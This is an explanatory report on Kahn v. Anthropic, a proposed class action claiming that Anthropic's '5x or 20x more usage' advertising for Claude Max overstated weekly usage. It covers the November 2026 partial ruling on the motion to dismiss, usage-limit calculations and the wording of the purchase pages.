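# The lawsuit over how Anthropic advertised Claude Max (Kahn v. Anthropic)

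## The case, the plans and the November 2026 ruling

On 6 November 2026, Alex Tse, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic must defend part of a lawsuit over how it advertised Claude Max, its most expensive individual subscription to its AI assistant, Claude. Anthropic had promised Max buyers "5x or 20x more usage" than Claude Pro, its basic paid plan. Two subscribers sued, alleging that the promise holds only within a five-hour stretch of use, and that over a week or a month a Max plan gives far less than five or twenty times as much usage as Pro.

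Anthropic had asked Tse to dismiss the whole case. He granted that request in part and denied it in part in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss*. He called the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let the case go forward, but he did not decide whether Anthropic had misled anyone. The legal news service Law360 reported in *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* that he had "trimmed" the case.

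### The parties

Karl Kahn of Washington, DC, started the lawsuit. According to his original complaint, *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), he first subscribed to Claude around 23 June 2025, on the Pro plan. He moved to the $100 Max plan on 5 January 2026 and to the $200 one on 21 April, and sued less than two months after that. As The Next Web retold it in *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max plans*, he had gone from casual use to heavy programming. He alleges that the caps on the $200 plan soon began cutting him off, so that he had to stop work, ration his prompts or pay extra.

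Solomon Smith joined Kahn in a later version of the complaint. Smith upgraded to the $100 plan and alleges that he then had to ration or postpone his use of Claude and change the way he worked.

Kahn and Smith want to sue on behalf of other Max subscribers too. American law lets a few people bring a class action for a larger group with the same grievance, which makes it practical to sue over sums that hardly anyone would hire their own lawyer to recover, such as a monthly fee of $100. A judge has to approve the class first. Tse has not yet done so, so the other subscribers are only a proposed class and his ruling does not bind them. The Next Web reported in June that the proposed class reaches back to April 2024, but this must be a slip for April 2025, since Anthropic did not sell Max before then.

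Anthropic, the defendant, is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. It is based in San Francisco, and its subscribers agree by contract to bring disputes to the courts there, which helps explain why a Washington resident is suing in California. The claims are based on state law, but a federal court can hear a class action of that kind if enough money and enough people are involved. Kahn alleges that this one meets both thresholds, with more than $5 million at stake and more than a hundred class members. He asked for damages, restitution (the return of money that buyers paid) and an injunction (a court order to stop or change a practice).

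Anthropic denies that it deceived anyone. It argues that the subscribers are ignoring what it actually promised, according to Law360's summary in *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. It told the court that the multiplier applies to each session of use and pointed to a help page that explains this.

### The plans and their two limits

Anthropic offers individuals a free tier of Claude and three paid plans. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, or $17 a month if paid yearly. The lawsuit concerns the other two, Claude Max 5x at $100 a month and Claude Max 20x at $200 a month. Anthropic renamed the Max plans about a week before the ruling, but the court papers use the older names. Companies can buy separate Team and Enterprise plans, which are not part of the case.

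All three paid plans include Claude Code, Anthropic's "agentic" programming tool, but the free tier does not. When a user gives Claude Code a task, it reads the user's files, writes code, runs it and fixes what fails, all by itself. One request can start a long run of work, and some users run several copies at once, so a programmer can use up an allowance much faster than someone who only chats. Tse noted that Anthropic distinguishes the paid plans mainly by how much usage each provides. A Pro subscriber who upgrades to Max, at five or ten times the price, is therefore mostly paying for more usage.

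If the multipliers are right and a month of Pro use counts as one unit, Pro costs $20 a unit, Max 5x also costs $20 ($100 for five units), and Max 20x costs $10 ($200 for twenty). That matches the "Save 50%" label that Anthropic's checkout page showed beside Max 20x. Kahn alleges that the multiplier and the saving are both false.

Two caps limit how much a subscriber can use Claude. The session limit applies to each five-hour window, and a subscriber who reaches it can wait for the window to reset or buy more usage. The weekly limit applies to total use over seven days, and a subscriber can reach it with plenty of session allowance left. Max plans give a multiple of Pro's allowance under each cap, and the dispute exists because the two multiples differ. Max 20x gives twenty times Pro's allowance per session, but the plaintiffs calculate that it gives only six times Pro's allowance per week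 with Sonnet 4, one of the AI models behind Claude. For Max 5x, they calculate a weekly multiple of 3.5.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Pro allowed 10 units of work per session and 100 per week. A Pro subscriber could use ten full sessions before reaching the weekly limit. A plan with twenty times the session allowance and six times the weekly one would allow 200 units per session and 600 per week. Its subscriber could do far more in an afternoon and six times as much in a week, but would reach the weekly limit after three full sessions. Someone who bought the bigger plan to work intensively every day may well feel that it runs out sooner than the smaller one did.

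Anthropic launched Max in April 2025 and announced weekly limits only in late July. In the plan's first months, no weekly cap limited the total use a subscriber could get from the session multiplier.

### How the case reached the ruling

The dates up to June 2026 come mostly from Kahn's original complaint, and the later ones from the court's order and from press reports.

- March 2023: Anthropic launched Claude. It began selling Pro in September of that year.
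- April 2025: Anthropic launched Max.
- About 28 July 2025: Anthropic emailed subscribers to announce weekly limits, with separate messages for Pro, Max 5x and Max 20x. The limits took effect in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* (2026).
- 14 June 2026: Kahn filed the original complaint, as the only named plaintiff.
- Between June and early September 2026: Anthropic filed a first motion to dismiss.
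- 8 September 2026: the plaintiffs filed an expanded complaint, going by the date that Engadget gives.
- Late September 2026, probably Tuesday the 22nd: Anthropic moved to dismiss the expanded complaint. The 22nd would be 14 days after the new filing, the time that federal rules normally allow for responding to an amended complaint.
- 6 November 2026: Tse ruled on that second motion.

The September filing is almost certainly part of the same case Kahn brought in June, although several outlets took it for a second lawsuit. Engadget wrote of a "new" class action that followed the one a single subscriber had brought in June. But the lawyers behind the September filing, Monica Vaca and Kati Daffan, both formerly of the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency), are also the first two lawyers named on Kahn's June complaint. The technology site tbreak, drawing on a report in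 The Verge, described a complaint that the plaintiffs had withdrawn and then re-filed in expanded form. Tse's order removes most of the remaining doubt, because it carries the case number that the court assigned in June and deals with a "consolidated" complaint by Kahn and Smith.

Courts often use the word "consolidated" after merging two or more suits, so Smith may have first filed his own suit, which would now be part of this one. The site tbreak dates the first filing to July, but the court's stamp on the complaint is dated 14 June.

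Isabelo Pascual has brought a second, separate proposed class action about Claude subscriptions in the same federal court, the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks reported in *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026). He alleges that Anthropic kept charging Pro and Max subscribers full price in the spring of 2026 while the service was working badly and session limits ran down faster at busy hours. Kahn and Smith object instead to what Anthropic promised when it sold the plans.

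### What a motion to dismiss decides

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what they say happened and which laws they think it broke. Before responding to the facts, a defendant can file a motion to dismiss, a request to end some or all of the claims on the ground that they would fail even if everything in the complaint were true.

The judge therefore assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, reads them in the way most favourable to the plaintiffs, and asks whether they add up to a plausible claim under the law. Nobody testifies at this stage, and Anthropic does not have to hand over its records of how much its subscribers used or get a chance to prove the plaintiffs' numbers wrong. The test is also fairly easy to pass in advertising cases, since judges usually treat whether an advertisement deceives people as a question of fact, to be decided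 later.

Tse wrote that reasonable consumers could plausibly expect five or twenty times more usage per month, and then added, "But they don't." He was assuming, as he had to at this stage, that the complaint's allegations were true, and was not finding that Anthropic gave its customers less than it had promised. For the weekly figures he cited a table in the complaint, which the plaintiffs' lawyers had worked out from Anthropic's emails of July 2025. Anthropic can still dispute that table, and the plaintiffs will eventually have to support it with evidence.

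Both sides agree that Max has a session limit and a weekly limit, and The Next Web pointed out in June that the weekly limits were never a secret. The parties disagree about what a buyer would have taken "20x more usage" to mean. Anthropic argues that the multiplier describes the session limit.

Surviving the motion still helps Kahn and Smith because the case can now move towards discovery, when each side can demand documents and data from the other. They can then ask Anthropic for its actual usage figures. A full dismissal would have left them with only their own calculations and a handful of complaints from other subscribers.

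### What survived

Kahn and Smith brought six claims, three of them under California consumer statutes. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) bars a list of deceptive practices in sales to consumers. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the False Advertising Law (FAL) are broader, but private plaintiffs who win under them can get only restitution and injunctions, not damages. The other three claims do not depend on those statutes. Negligent misrepresentation means making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it. Breach of contract means failing to deliver what an agreement promised. The implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which the law reads into every contract, bars each side from unfairly depriving the other of the contract's benefits.

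Tse dealt with Kahn and Smith separately under the CLRA. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the outcomes of the other five claims, relaying an account by Courthouse News.

| Claim | Kahn | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| CLRA | Dismissed, with leave to amend | Goes forward |
| UCL | Dismissed, with leave to amend | Dismissed, with leave to amend |
| FAL | Dismissed, with leave to amend | Dismissed, with leave to amend |
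| Negligent misrepresentation | Goes forward | Goes forward |
| Breach of contract | Goes forward | Goes forward |
| Implied covenant | Dismissed, with leave to amend | Dismissed, with leave to amend |

The last row relies on a small inference. Constantin reports that Tse rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening usage limits in the middle of billing periods. She does not use the words "implied covenant", but the implied covenant claim is the only one of the six that her account does not otherwise explain.

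Tse gave the plaintiffs leave to amend every claim he dismissed, which means they can rewrite those claims and try again. Kahn and Smith can file a new complaint or proceed with the claims that survived. If they amend, Anthropic can move to dismiss again; otherwise, it has to answer the surviving allegations, admitting or denying each. The latest press coverage, such as Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) of 10 November, is about the ruling itself. Any later filing will appear first on the court's docket, under case number 3:26-cv-05763.

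## How much usage the Max plans delivered

Tse had to accept the plaintiffs' usage figures as true, but others can compare them with Anthropic's own statements and one subscriber's measurements from early 2026. There is strong evidence that Max 20x gave far less than twenty times Pro's weekly allowance, with estimates ranging from about six to ten times. The evidence that Max 5x fell short is weaker. Anthropic's July 2025 estimates work out to 3.5 times Pro's weekly allowance, but Anthropic now states a multiple of five, and nobody outside the company has shown when the higher figure began to apply.

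### How the two limits combine

A plan's session and weekly multipliers together determine how soon a heavy user reaches the weekly limit. Suppose Pro's weekly limit allows N full sessions, meaning five-hour windows in which the subscriber uses the whole session allowance. If another plan multiplies the session limit by m and the weekly limit by w, its weekly limit allows N × w/m full sessions, because each full session uses m times as much.

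The values of m come from Anthropic, whose help page *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* listed the plans by December 2025 as providing 5x and 20x more usage "per session" than Pro. The plaintiffs' weekly figures are 3.5 and 6, so w/m is 3.5/5 = 0.7 for Max 5x and 6/20 = 0.3 for Max 20x. If Pro allows ten full sessions a week, as in the earlier example, Max 5x allows seven and Max 20x allows three.

A subscriber who upgrades and then works as before does not run out sooner. On these figures, the same work uses up the weekly allowance on Max 20x at a sixth of the rate it does on Pro. Subscribers run out early when they fill the larger sessions, which is easy to do without noticing because a small session limit forces breaks that spread the work over the week. Kahn quotes one subscriber who switched to Max 20x after almost a year on Max 5x and used half of the weekly allowance in under 36 hours.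 That subscriber felt that the weekly limit was much the same as before and that the larger sessions only used it up faster.

### Anthropic's estimates of July 2025

The plaintiffs' weekly multiples are based on emails in which Anthropic told subscribers that it would add two weekly limits to the existing five-hour limit from 28 August 2025. One covered overall usage, and the other covered only Opus 4, then its top model. Anthropic blamed account sharing, the resale of access and people who ran Claude in the background day and night. It added, in posts quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200 plan. It expected the new limits to apply to less than 5% of subscribers.

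Each email also estimated how many hours of use per week "most" subscribers to that plan could expect. Kahn's lawyers compared the three estimates. The Max figures can be checked independently, because Stark Insider's *Anthropic adds weekly limits to Claude cites abuses* (2025) includes the text of the Max 20x email, and Hacker News user thebestmoshe posted the Max 5x email in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*. The table below recreates the lawyers' comparison and adds the hours for Opus 4.

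| Plan | Sonnet 4, hours per week | Multiple of Pro | Hours that would match the advertised multiple | Opus 4, hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40–80 | 1 | 40–80 | No estimate |
| Max 5x | 140–280 | 3.5 | 200–400 | 15–35 |
| Max 20x | 240–480 | 6 | 800–1,600 | 24–40 |

Max 5x gives 3.5 times as many Sonnet 4 hours as Pro at both ends of the ranges (140/40 and 280/80), and Max 20x gives 6 times as many (240/40 and 480/80). Max 20x gives only 1.7 times as many hours as Max 5x, although its advertised multiple is four times as high.

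Kahn argues that no single subscriber could have worked this out, because Anthropic sent each person only the email for their own plan. But journalists had all three estimates. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* listed them in July 2025 and pointed out that the $200 plan's multiple was now closer to six than to twenty.

By the emails' estimates, Max 20x gives 1.6 times as many hours of Opus 4 as Max 5x at the bottom of the ranges (24/15) and 1.1 times as many at the top (40/35). Anthropic gave Pro subscribers no Opus estimate, so Kahn's lawyers assumed that Pro's allowance was a fifth of the Max 5x allowance, or 3 to 7 hours. Dividing the Max 20x hours by that gives 8 at the bottom and 5.7 at the top, which is where the complaint's figure of "six to eight times" Pro comes from.

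This assumption favours Anthropic because it uses Max 5x's full advertised multiple for Opus 4, even though the same complaint disputes that multiple for Sonnet 4. If Max 5x instead gave 3.5 times Pro's Opus hours, Pro's share would be about 4.3 to 10 hours, and Max 20x would give only 4 to 5.6 times as much as Pro. The Pro figure is a guess under either assumption. The Sonnet 4 multiple of six is more reliable because it is calculated entirely from Anthropic's figures for hours.

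### How far to trust the hours

Anthropic offered the hours as estimates, and the top of each Sonnet 4 range is double the bottom. It warned Pro subscribers that their hours would vary with their settings and the size of their codebase (the collection of program files they work on). Kahn's lawyers compare bottom with bottom and top with top, which makes sense for one person doing the same kind of work on different plans, but two different people could get quite different hours. Comparing the top of a Max range with the bottom of Pro's gives the highest possible ratios, 480/40 = 12 for Max 20x and 280/40 = 7 for Max 5x. Max 20x therefore falls short of twenty times Pro's hours under any comparison of these ranges, while the advertised five times for Max 5x is within the possible range.

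Hours are also a poor unit for this purpose. AI companies measure and price their models' work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An hour of Claude Code may use many more tokens on a large project than on a small one. If Max subscribers tend to have bigger projects than Pro subscribers, an allowance of five times as many tokens would give them fewer than five times as many hours. It is unclear from the emails whose habits Anthropic had in mind when it estimated the hours for each plan.

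Anthropic told most Max 20x subscribers to expect 240 to 480 hours of use a week, though a week has only 168 hours. Kahn's lawyers presume that the figures count several copies of Claude Code running at once. On that basis, using the 1,600 hours at the top of a true twentyfold allowance would take between nine and ten copies running nonstop all week. Few people work like that, but a buyer who wanted to could have used the full twentyfold allowance.

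Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers, which supports its side. If the estimate was right, most subscribers never reached the weekly cap at first, and the weekly multiplier made no practical difference to them. But the estimate covered Pro and Max subscribers together, and the heaviest users are the most likely to pay $200. It also reflected usage in July 2025, when Claude Code was much newer.

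### One full session as a share of the week

Kahn reports that after he moved to Max 20x, a single fully used session could take up 15% of his weekly allowance. At that rate, the allowance covers about 6.7 full sessions a week. Someone who used full sessions back to back would reach the weekly limit after roughly 33 hours and then wait more than five days for the reset.

Dobrushskiy, a subscriber with no part in the case, had measured almost exactly the same thing. *Claude Max $100 vs $200* describes his program, which hands programming tasks to Claude Code. About once a minute, it records the percentages of his session and weekly limits that Anthropic's system reports he has used. Between 22 February and 1 March 2026 he happened to switch from Max 5x to Max 20x, which let him compare the plans under similar work.

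He added up every rise in the session percentage and compared the total with the rise in the weekly percentage. In just over five days on Max 5x, he used the equivalent of 9.8 full sessions and 80% of his weekly limit. Each full session therefore used about 8.2% of the limit, which allowed 12.2 full sessions per week. A second, shorter stretch on Max 5x gave a figure of 11.2. On Max 20x, he used the equivalent of 1.5 full sessions and 22% of his weekly limit, so each full session used 15.1% and the limit allowed 6.6 per week.

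Based on the advertised multipliers, a Max 20x session is four times as large as a Max 5x session. A week of Max 20x therefore provides 4 × 6.6/12.2, or about 2.2, times as much usage as a week of Max 5x. That is more than the 1.7 in the July 2025 estimates but far less than four. Kahn quotes another subscriber, who used a tool that tallies Claude Code usage and put the ratio at 1.4 to 2.5.

Dobrushskiy's numbers have limits, most of which he lists himself. He had less than two days of data on Max 20x, during which he never used more than 47% of a single session's allowance. About 95% of his work used Opus, and all of it was automated programming rather than chat. He took the factor of four from the plans' names rather than measuring it. He was never on Pro during the test, so his figures compare the two Max plans only with each other, while Anthropic advertised them by comparison with Pro.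 Still, he took his readings from Anthropic's own meter, which makes them better evidence than a subscriber's impression that the allowance ran out quickly.

### How the limits have changed

The proposed class goes back to April 2025, when Max had only a five-hour limit, which Anthropic described in an early version of its help page. Anthropic added weekly limits in August 2025 and has changed the limits many times since.

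Anthropic doubled both limits in the last week of December 2025 as a holiday promotion, according to pforret's *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*. When the promotion ended, some developers complained that they had about 60% less capacity than before the holiday, and Anthropic replied that it had only returned to the standard limits. In early 2026, according to the same timeline, Anthropic also removed the special caps on Opus for subscribers with access to Opus 4.5. After that, the Opus 4 hours in the July emails no longer matched a separate limit.

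The larger changes came on 6 May 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it was doubling the five-hour limits in Claude Code for Pro and Max. It also stopped lowering those limits at peak hours. It did not announce an increase in the weekly limit. Subscribers could now do twice as much in a five-hour session, but two full sessions used as much of the weekly allowance as four had before.

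One week later, Anthropic temporarily raised the weekly limits in Claude Code by 50% and left the five-hour limits unchanged, according to its page *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). It extended the offer first to 19 August and then, according to a later version of the page, to 31 August.

At the end of August Anthropic announced that weekly limits in Claude Code would be permanently 25% above the standard level from 14 September, and that the 50% increase would stay until then. *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) reported this as a rise. The blogger Reece (2026) quoted the full announcement, in which Anthropic acknowledged that the change meant a 17% cut from the level subscribers then had (1.25/1.5 = 0.83), and called it "bad news". Both descriptions are correct because they use different baselines.

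The first row of the next table gives Dobrushskiy's measurements. The other rows show what those measurements would become after the May and September changes if Anthropic applied the changes exactly as announced and altered nothing else.

| Period in 2026 | Session limit in Claude Code | Weekly limit in Claude Code | Full sessions per week, Max 5x | Full sessions per week, Max 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
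| Late February | Standard | Standard | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| 6–12 May | Doubled | Standard | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 13 May–13 September | Doubled | 50% higher | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| From 14 September | Doubled | 25% higher | 7.6 | 4.1 |

The complaint does not say which day Kahn made his observation, but these figures help to date it. He bought Max 20x on 21 April 2026. If the table is right, a full session used about 15% of the weekly allowance until 5 May, 30% for the following week and 20% from 13 May. So he probably saw the 15% figure during his first two weeks on the plan. By the time he sued in June, a full session would have used a larger share of his weekly allowance, but both his session and weekly allowances would have been bigger than in April.

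Anthropic applied each of these changes to Pro and Max by the same percentage. The changes altered how much work a subscriber could do and how many full sessions fitted into a week, but not how many times more usage Max provided than Pro. When Max subscribers got 50% more usage per week in May, for example, Pro subscribers did too. The promotions therefore do not by themselves answer the plaintiffs' complaint, and they cannot explain how a weekly multiple of 3.5 could have become five.

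### The ratios today

Anthropic now publishes the plans' weekly limits as multiples of Pro's. By late November 2026, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* listed five times Pro's weekly limit for the $100 plan (Max 5x, renamed Max) and ten times for the $200 plan (Max 20x, renamed Ultra). Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* likewise offers five times Pro's usage "every five hours and every week" on the $100 plan.

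At these ratios, w/m is 5/5 = 1 for Max 5x, so its subscribers can fill as many sessions per week as Pro subscribers. On Max 20x, accounts that Anthropic has verified no longer have a five-hour limit, and the weekly cap is the main limit left. The pricing table no longer includes the number twenty.

It is unclear how long the multiples of five and ten have applied. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported on 30 October that both plans kept the same weekly allowances when Anthropic renamed them. If so, and if Anthropic did not lower Pro's allowance at about the same time, Max 5x already gave five times Pro's weekly usage before the renaming.

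Dobrushskiy's measurements allow a rough test of whether this was already true in February. Pro has a single weekly allowance, so working backwards from either Max plan should give the same number of full Pro sessions per week. With the July 2025 multiples, his figures give 12.2/0.7 = 17 from Max 5x and 6.6/0.3 = 22 from Max 20x. With today's multiples of five and ten, they give 12.2/1 = 12 and 6.6/0.5 = 13, a much closer match. This does not prove that today's multiples already applied, because other pairs would fit too, such as 3.5 for Max 5x and 7.6 for Max 20x.

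Two plausible explanations would reconcile the ratios of 3.5 and 6 with those of five and ten. Anthropic may have raised the Max plans' weekly limits relative to Pro's after July 2025, without an announcement that outsiders noticed. Or the limits may have been five and ten times Pro's from the start, and the ratios in hours were lower because Max subscribers use more tokens per hour. A typical Max 20x subscriber would then have to use about 1.7 times as many tokens per hour as a typical Pro subscriber, and a typical Max 5x subscriber about 1.4 times as many. That is believable, because heavy users of Claude Code are the people who buy Max.

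Anthropic's internal records should show which explanation is right, and the answer matters more for Smith than for Kahn. If Max 5x always gave five times Pro's weekly usage, Smith received the advertised multiple per week as well as per session. Kahn also bought Max 20x, which gave no more than about ten times Pro's weekly usage under either explanation.

The usage figures Anthropic publishes for Max are still multiples of Pro's allowance, but it does not tell buyers how many tokens or hours that allowance contains. The amount of usage in "five times Pro" can therefore change whenever Pro's allowance does. Anthropic also reserves the right to add further weekly or monthly caps at its discretion, a practice the plaintiffs have challenged in part. The multiples do not apply to Fable, one of Anthropic's newest models, because Pro includes no allowance for it. Subscribers to the two larger plans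 can use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable, while Pro subscribers must buy separate credits.

### Whether Max 20x saved 50%

The "Save 50%" label compared Max 20x with Max 5x. Max 20x costs twice as much, so it halves the price of usage only if it provides four times as much usage. If Max 20x provides r times as much usage as Max 5x, the saving per unit of usage is 1 − 2/r. The saving is 50% when r is 4 and zero when r is 2. When r is below 2, the same amount of usage costs more on Max 20x than on Max 5x.

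The table sets the advertised price per unit of Pro usage beside the prices that follow from the weekly multiples.

| How usage is counted | Max 5x, per unit | Max 20x, per unit | Saving on Max 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised multiples (5 and 20) | $20 | $10 | 50% |
| Weekly Sonnet 4 hours, July 2025 (3.5 and 6) | $28.60 | $33.30 | None; 17% dearer |
| Weekly multiples published in late 2026 (5 and 10) | $20 | $20 | None |

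Dobrushskiy's ratio of about 2.2 would make Max 20x roughly 7% cheaper per unit of weekly usage. He concluded that the two plans offer about the same value for money over a week.

Kahn's lawyers make the same point in dollars per hour. They multiply the weekly hours in Anthropic's emails by 4.3 weeks and divide the monthly price by the result. An hour of Sonnet 4 costs 5 to 11 cents on Pro, 8 to 16 cents on Max 5x and 9 to 19 cents on Max 20x. The gap is wider for Opus 4, at $0.66 to $1.55 an hour on Max 5x and $1.16 to $1.93 on Max 20x. On these figures, Pro is the best value for Sonnet 4, and a subscriber who moved from Max 5x to Max 20x to save money on Opus 4 paid 25% to 75% more per hour. The dollar amounts have the same weaknesses as the hour figures used to calculate them, and they assume that the subscriber uses the whole weekly allowance.

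The label is accurate for session capacity. Max 20x gives four times the session allowance of Max 5x for twice the price, so someone who works in occasional long bursts and never comes near the weekly limit pays half as much per unit of session capacity. A subscriber who works hard every day runs into the weekly limit, and none of the available estimates of that person's saving comes close to 50%.

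## What buyers were told before they paid

Anthropic advertised Max as giving "5x or 20x more usage than Pro", but did not state on the screens a buyer had to pass through what period the multipliers covered. In a help article two links away, it explained that they applied per session. According to the plaintiffs, neither the sales screens nor the linked articles gave the weekly multiplier as of June 2026.

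### The purchase screens

Kahn's original complaint, the *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026), reproduces the purchase screens. His lawyers filed it in June, so it probably shows the screens as they looked that spring.

A new customer starts on the front page of claude.com, which promotes Claude Code. To create an account, the customer must tick a box agreeing to Anthropic's Consumer Terms and acceptable use rules. The site moves on to the plans only after this step, so a buyer on this route accepts the contract before choosing what to buy.

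The next page, headed "Plans that grow with you", compares the free tier, Pro and Max. The main benefit it lists for Max is "Choose 5x or 20x more usage than Pro". Anthropic used the same line on its public pricing page in May 2026, above higher output limits and early access to new features. The multiplier was the only benefit in that list with a number.

Clicking "Get Max plan" led to a screen where the buyer picked one of the two Max plans. Anthropic repeated each plan's multiplier beside its price there and put a "Save 50%" label next to Max 20x. It did not say what the buyer would save 50% on. If the label meant a saving per unit of usage, it depended on the multipliers, and Anthropic had not stated the period they applied to.

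The payment form is further down that screen. Before clicking "Subscribe", the buyer must enter card details and tick a second box, agreeing that Anthropic will charge the card every month until the buyer cancels. The box links to the Consumer Terms again. The monthly billing period is therefore the only period the buyer has to agree to, and the plaintiffs argue that "20x more usage" naturally means usage over that month.

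Existing subscribers can also upgrade in Claude's desktop app. Clicking "adjust plan" on the billing page opens a version of the plans page that shows only Pro and Max. Choosing Max opens a page much like the web checkout, which also shows details of their current plan. Kahn says he saw pages like these both times he upgraded, and that he relied on the multipliers and, for Max 20x, on the 50% saving.

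He was a Pro subscriber when Anthropic emailed Pro subscribers about weekly limits in July 2025, so he had probably heard of them before he bought Max. This helps Anthropic somewhat, because he could have asked how the weekly limit on Max compared. But someone who knows that Pro has two limits may also assume that a plan with "5x more usage" raises both fivefold.

### The asterisk and the linked pages

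Tse noted in his order that an asterisk followed the words "more usage" on the plans page. Kahn's original complaint quotes the claim without the asterisk but includes the footnote, which begins "Usage limits apply". The rest says that prices exclude tax and that Anthropic may change prices and plans at its discretion.

A buyer could read this footnote without leaving the pages that led to checkout. It disclosed that limits existed, but not their number, the periods they covered or whether the multipliers applied to all of them. In May 2026 the same asterisk also followed "More usage" in the list of Pro's benefits, so the footnote was a general notice about paid plans rather than an explanation of the Max figures. The complaint places the footnote at the bottom of the front page and the plans page, and does not mention one on the checkout screen.

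The words "usage limits" in the footnote link to Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices*, which mostly contains tips for making an allowance last, such as putting several questions into one message. In the version of 25 November 2026, Anthropic also lists things that affect usage, including attachments and the choice of model, and tells subscribers they can check their session and weekly limits in their settings. It directs readers to other pages for the size of each plan's allowance, as it did in the July 2025 version.

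One of those further links leads to the help article on Max. In the version of 16 December 2025, Anthropic said the plans gave five and twenty times more usage "per session" and that the session limit reset every five hours. It estimated that a subscriber having short conversations could send at least 225 messages per session on Max 5x and at least 900 on Max 20x. Dividing these figures by five and twenty gives 45 messages per session for Pro in both cases.

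The same article was much less clear about weekly limits. Anthropic wrote that it "may" restrict usage in other ways, "such as weekly and monthly caps", although weekly limits had already been in force for more than three months. By June 2026, according to the complaint, the article explained that weekly limits reset after seven days. It still did not say how Max's weekly limits compared with Pro's.

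Kahn's lawyers also argue that the 2026 article left the word "session" undefined, so a reader would take the multipliers to apply per week or per month. This is one of their weaker points, because the December version tied the session limit to five hours, and Tse cited the lawyers' own screenshot of the article when he wrote that Max gives five or twenty times more usage per five-hour session. The missing weekly multiplier is a stronger point for them, because a reader could understand the session claim and still not know how much less than twentyfold the weekly allowance was.

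The Max article also links to a general explanation of how limits work. Anthropic calls the usage limit a "conversation budget" there, and in the version of 29 October 2026 it says that paid plans have a session limit and weekly limits but gives no figure for either. Anthropic also writes that the budget determines "how long you can work with Claude Code", and Kahn's lawyers rely on this phrase to justify measuring the plans in hours.

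Buyers could subscribe without opening any of these three pages. The complaint describes the pages as "outside the sales funnel", and Engadget reported that Monica Vaca, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, made the same objection to the press. In a passage that Constantin quotes, Tse says the per-session explanation was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages". Anthropic argued in its first motion to dismiss that the terms of the plans clearly referred to extra usage per session, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Anthropic: Claude Usage Advertising Isn't Deceptive* (2026). That describes the help article fairly, but not the purchase screens. This does not settle whether a disclosure on a linked page is legally sufficient.

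Anthropic also defined Pro by comparison, which made it harder for buyers to work out what Max included. *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage* offered Pro subscribers at least five times the free tier's usage per session at peak hours, and *How do I increase my usage limits?* says the free tier's limit can vary with demand. At peak hours, a Max 20x session was therefore twenty times the Pro allowance, which was at least five times a free allowance that could change. The estimates of 225 and 900 messages were more concrete, but they applied to short chats and were little help to someone buying Max for Claude Code.

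### How the wording changed

Anthropic described the multipliers differently on different pages and at different dates. The table includes two Anthropic pages from outside the chain of links: *Where builders push boundaries*, which promoted Max, and *How much does the Max plan cost?*, a help article about prices.

| Version | Page | Wording | Period attached to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2025 | *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* | "20x more usage than Pro" | None |
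| 5 July 2025 | *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* | "20x more usage than Pro" | None |
| 29 July 2025 | *Where builders push boundaries* | "up to 20x more usage per session than Pro" | Session |
| 1 November 2025 | *How much does the Max plan cost?* | "20 times more usage than the Pro plan" | None |
| 16 December 2025 | *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* | "20x more usage per session than Pro" | Session |
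| May 2026 | Pricing page | "5x or 20x more usage than Pro" | None |
| 13 November 2026 | *What is the Max plan?* | "every five hours and every week" | Session and week |

The last row describes only the $100 plan, after Anthropic had renamed both.

Sometime between July and December 2025, Anthropic added "per session" to its main help article on Max. The distinction became important because weekly limits took effect in the same period. But Anthropic's pricing page still lacked the phrase in May 2026.

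The promotional page supports Anthropic's position because it shows that the company advertised the multiplier as applying per session the day after it announced weekly limits. But it also helps the plaintiffs, because it shows that this qualification fitted easily into a sales line, and they can ask why Anthropic left it off the screens where people paid.

In the earlier versions of the help article, below the unqualified multipliers, Anthropic gave the same message estimates "every 5 hours" and defined a session as the five hours after a subscriber's first message. It also warned that it might restrict Max subscribers who exceeded 50 sessions a month. In July 2025 Anthropic called this a "flexible benchmark" rather than a strict cut-off and calculated that 50 sessions came to as much as 250 hours. The benchmark was about a third of the 144 sessions that could fit in a 30-day month. Early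 buyers had no weekly limit, but those who found this article knew that Anthropic might restrict very heavy use over a month.

After the ruling, Anthropic also expanded its general article on limits. The version of 20 November 2026 explains the five-hour and weekly limits separately and adds the heading "Can usage limits change?", where Anthropic says it may adjust them at its discretion. The ruling may have prompted these additions, but Anthropic had renamed its plans only weeks earlier and had other reasons to revise its help pages.

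### The terms buyers accepted

Buyers could skip the help articles, but they had to accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), even if they didn't read them. The terms took effect on 8 October 2025 and applied when Kahn bought both of his Max plans. They contain no usage figures and state that the content and features of a subscription "will be described in the order process". The contract therefore refers subscribers to the purchase screens, where they had seen the multipliers, for the details of what they were buying.

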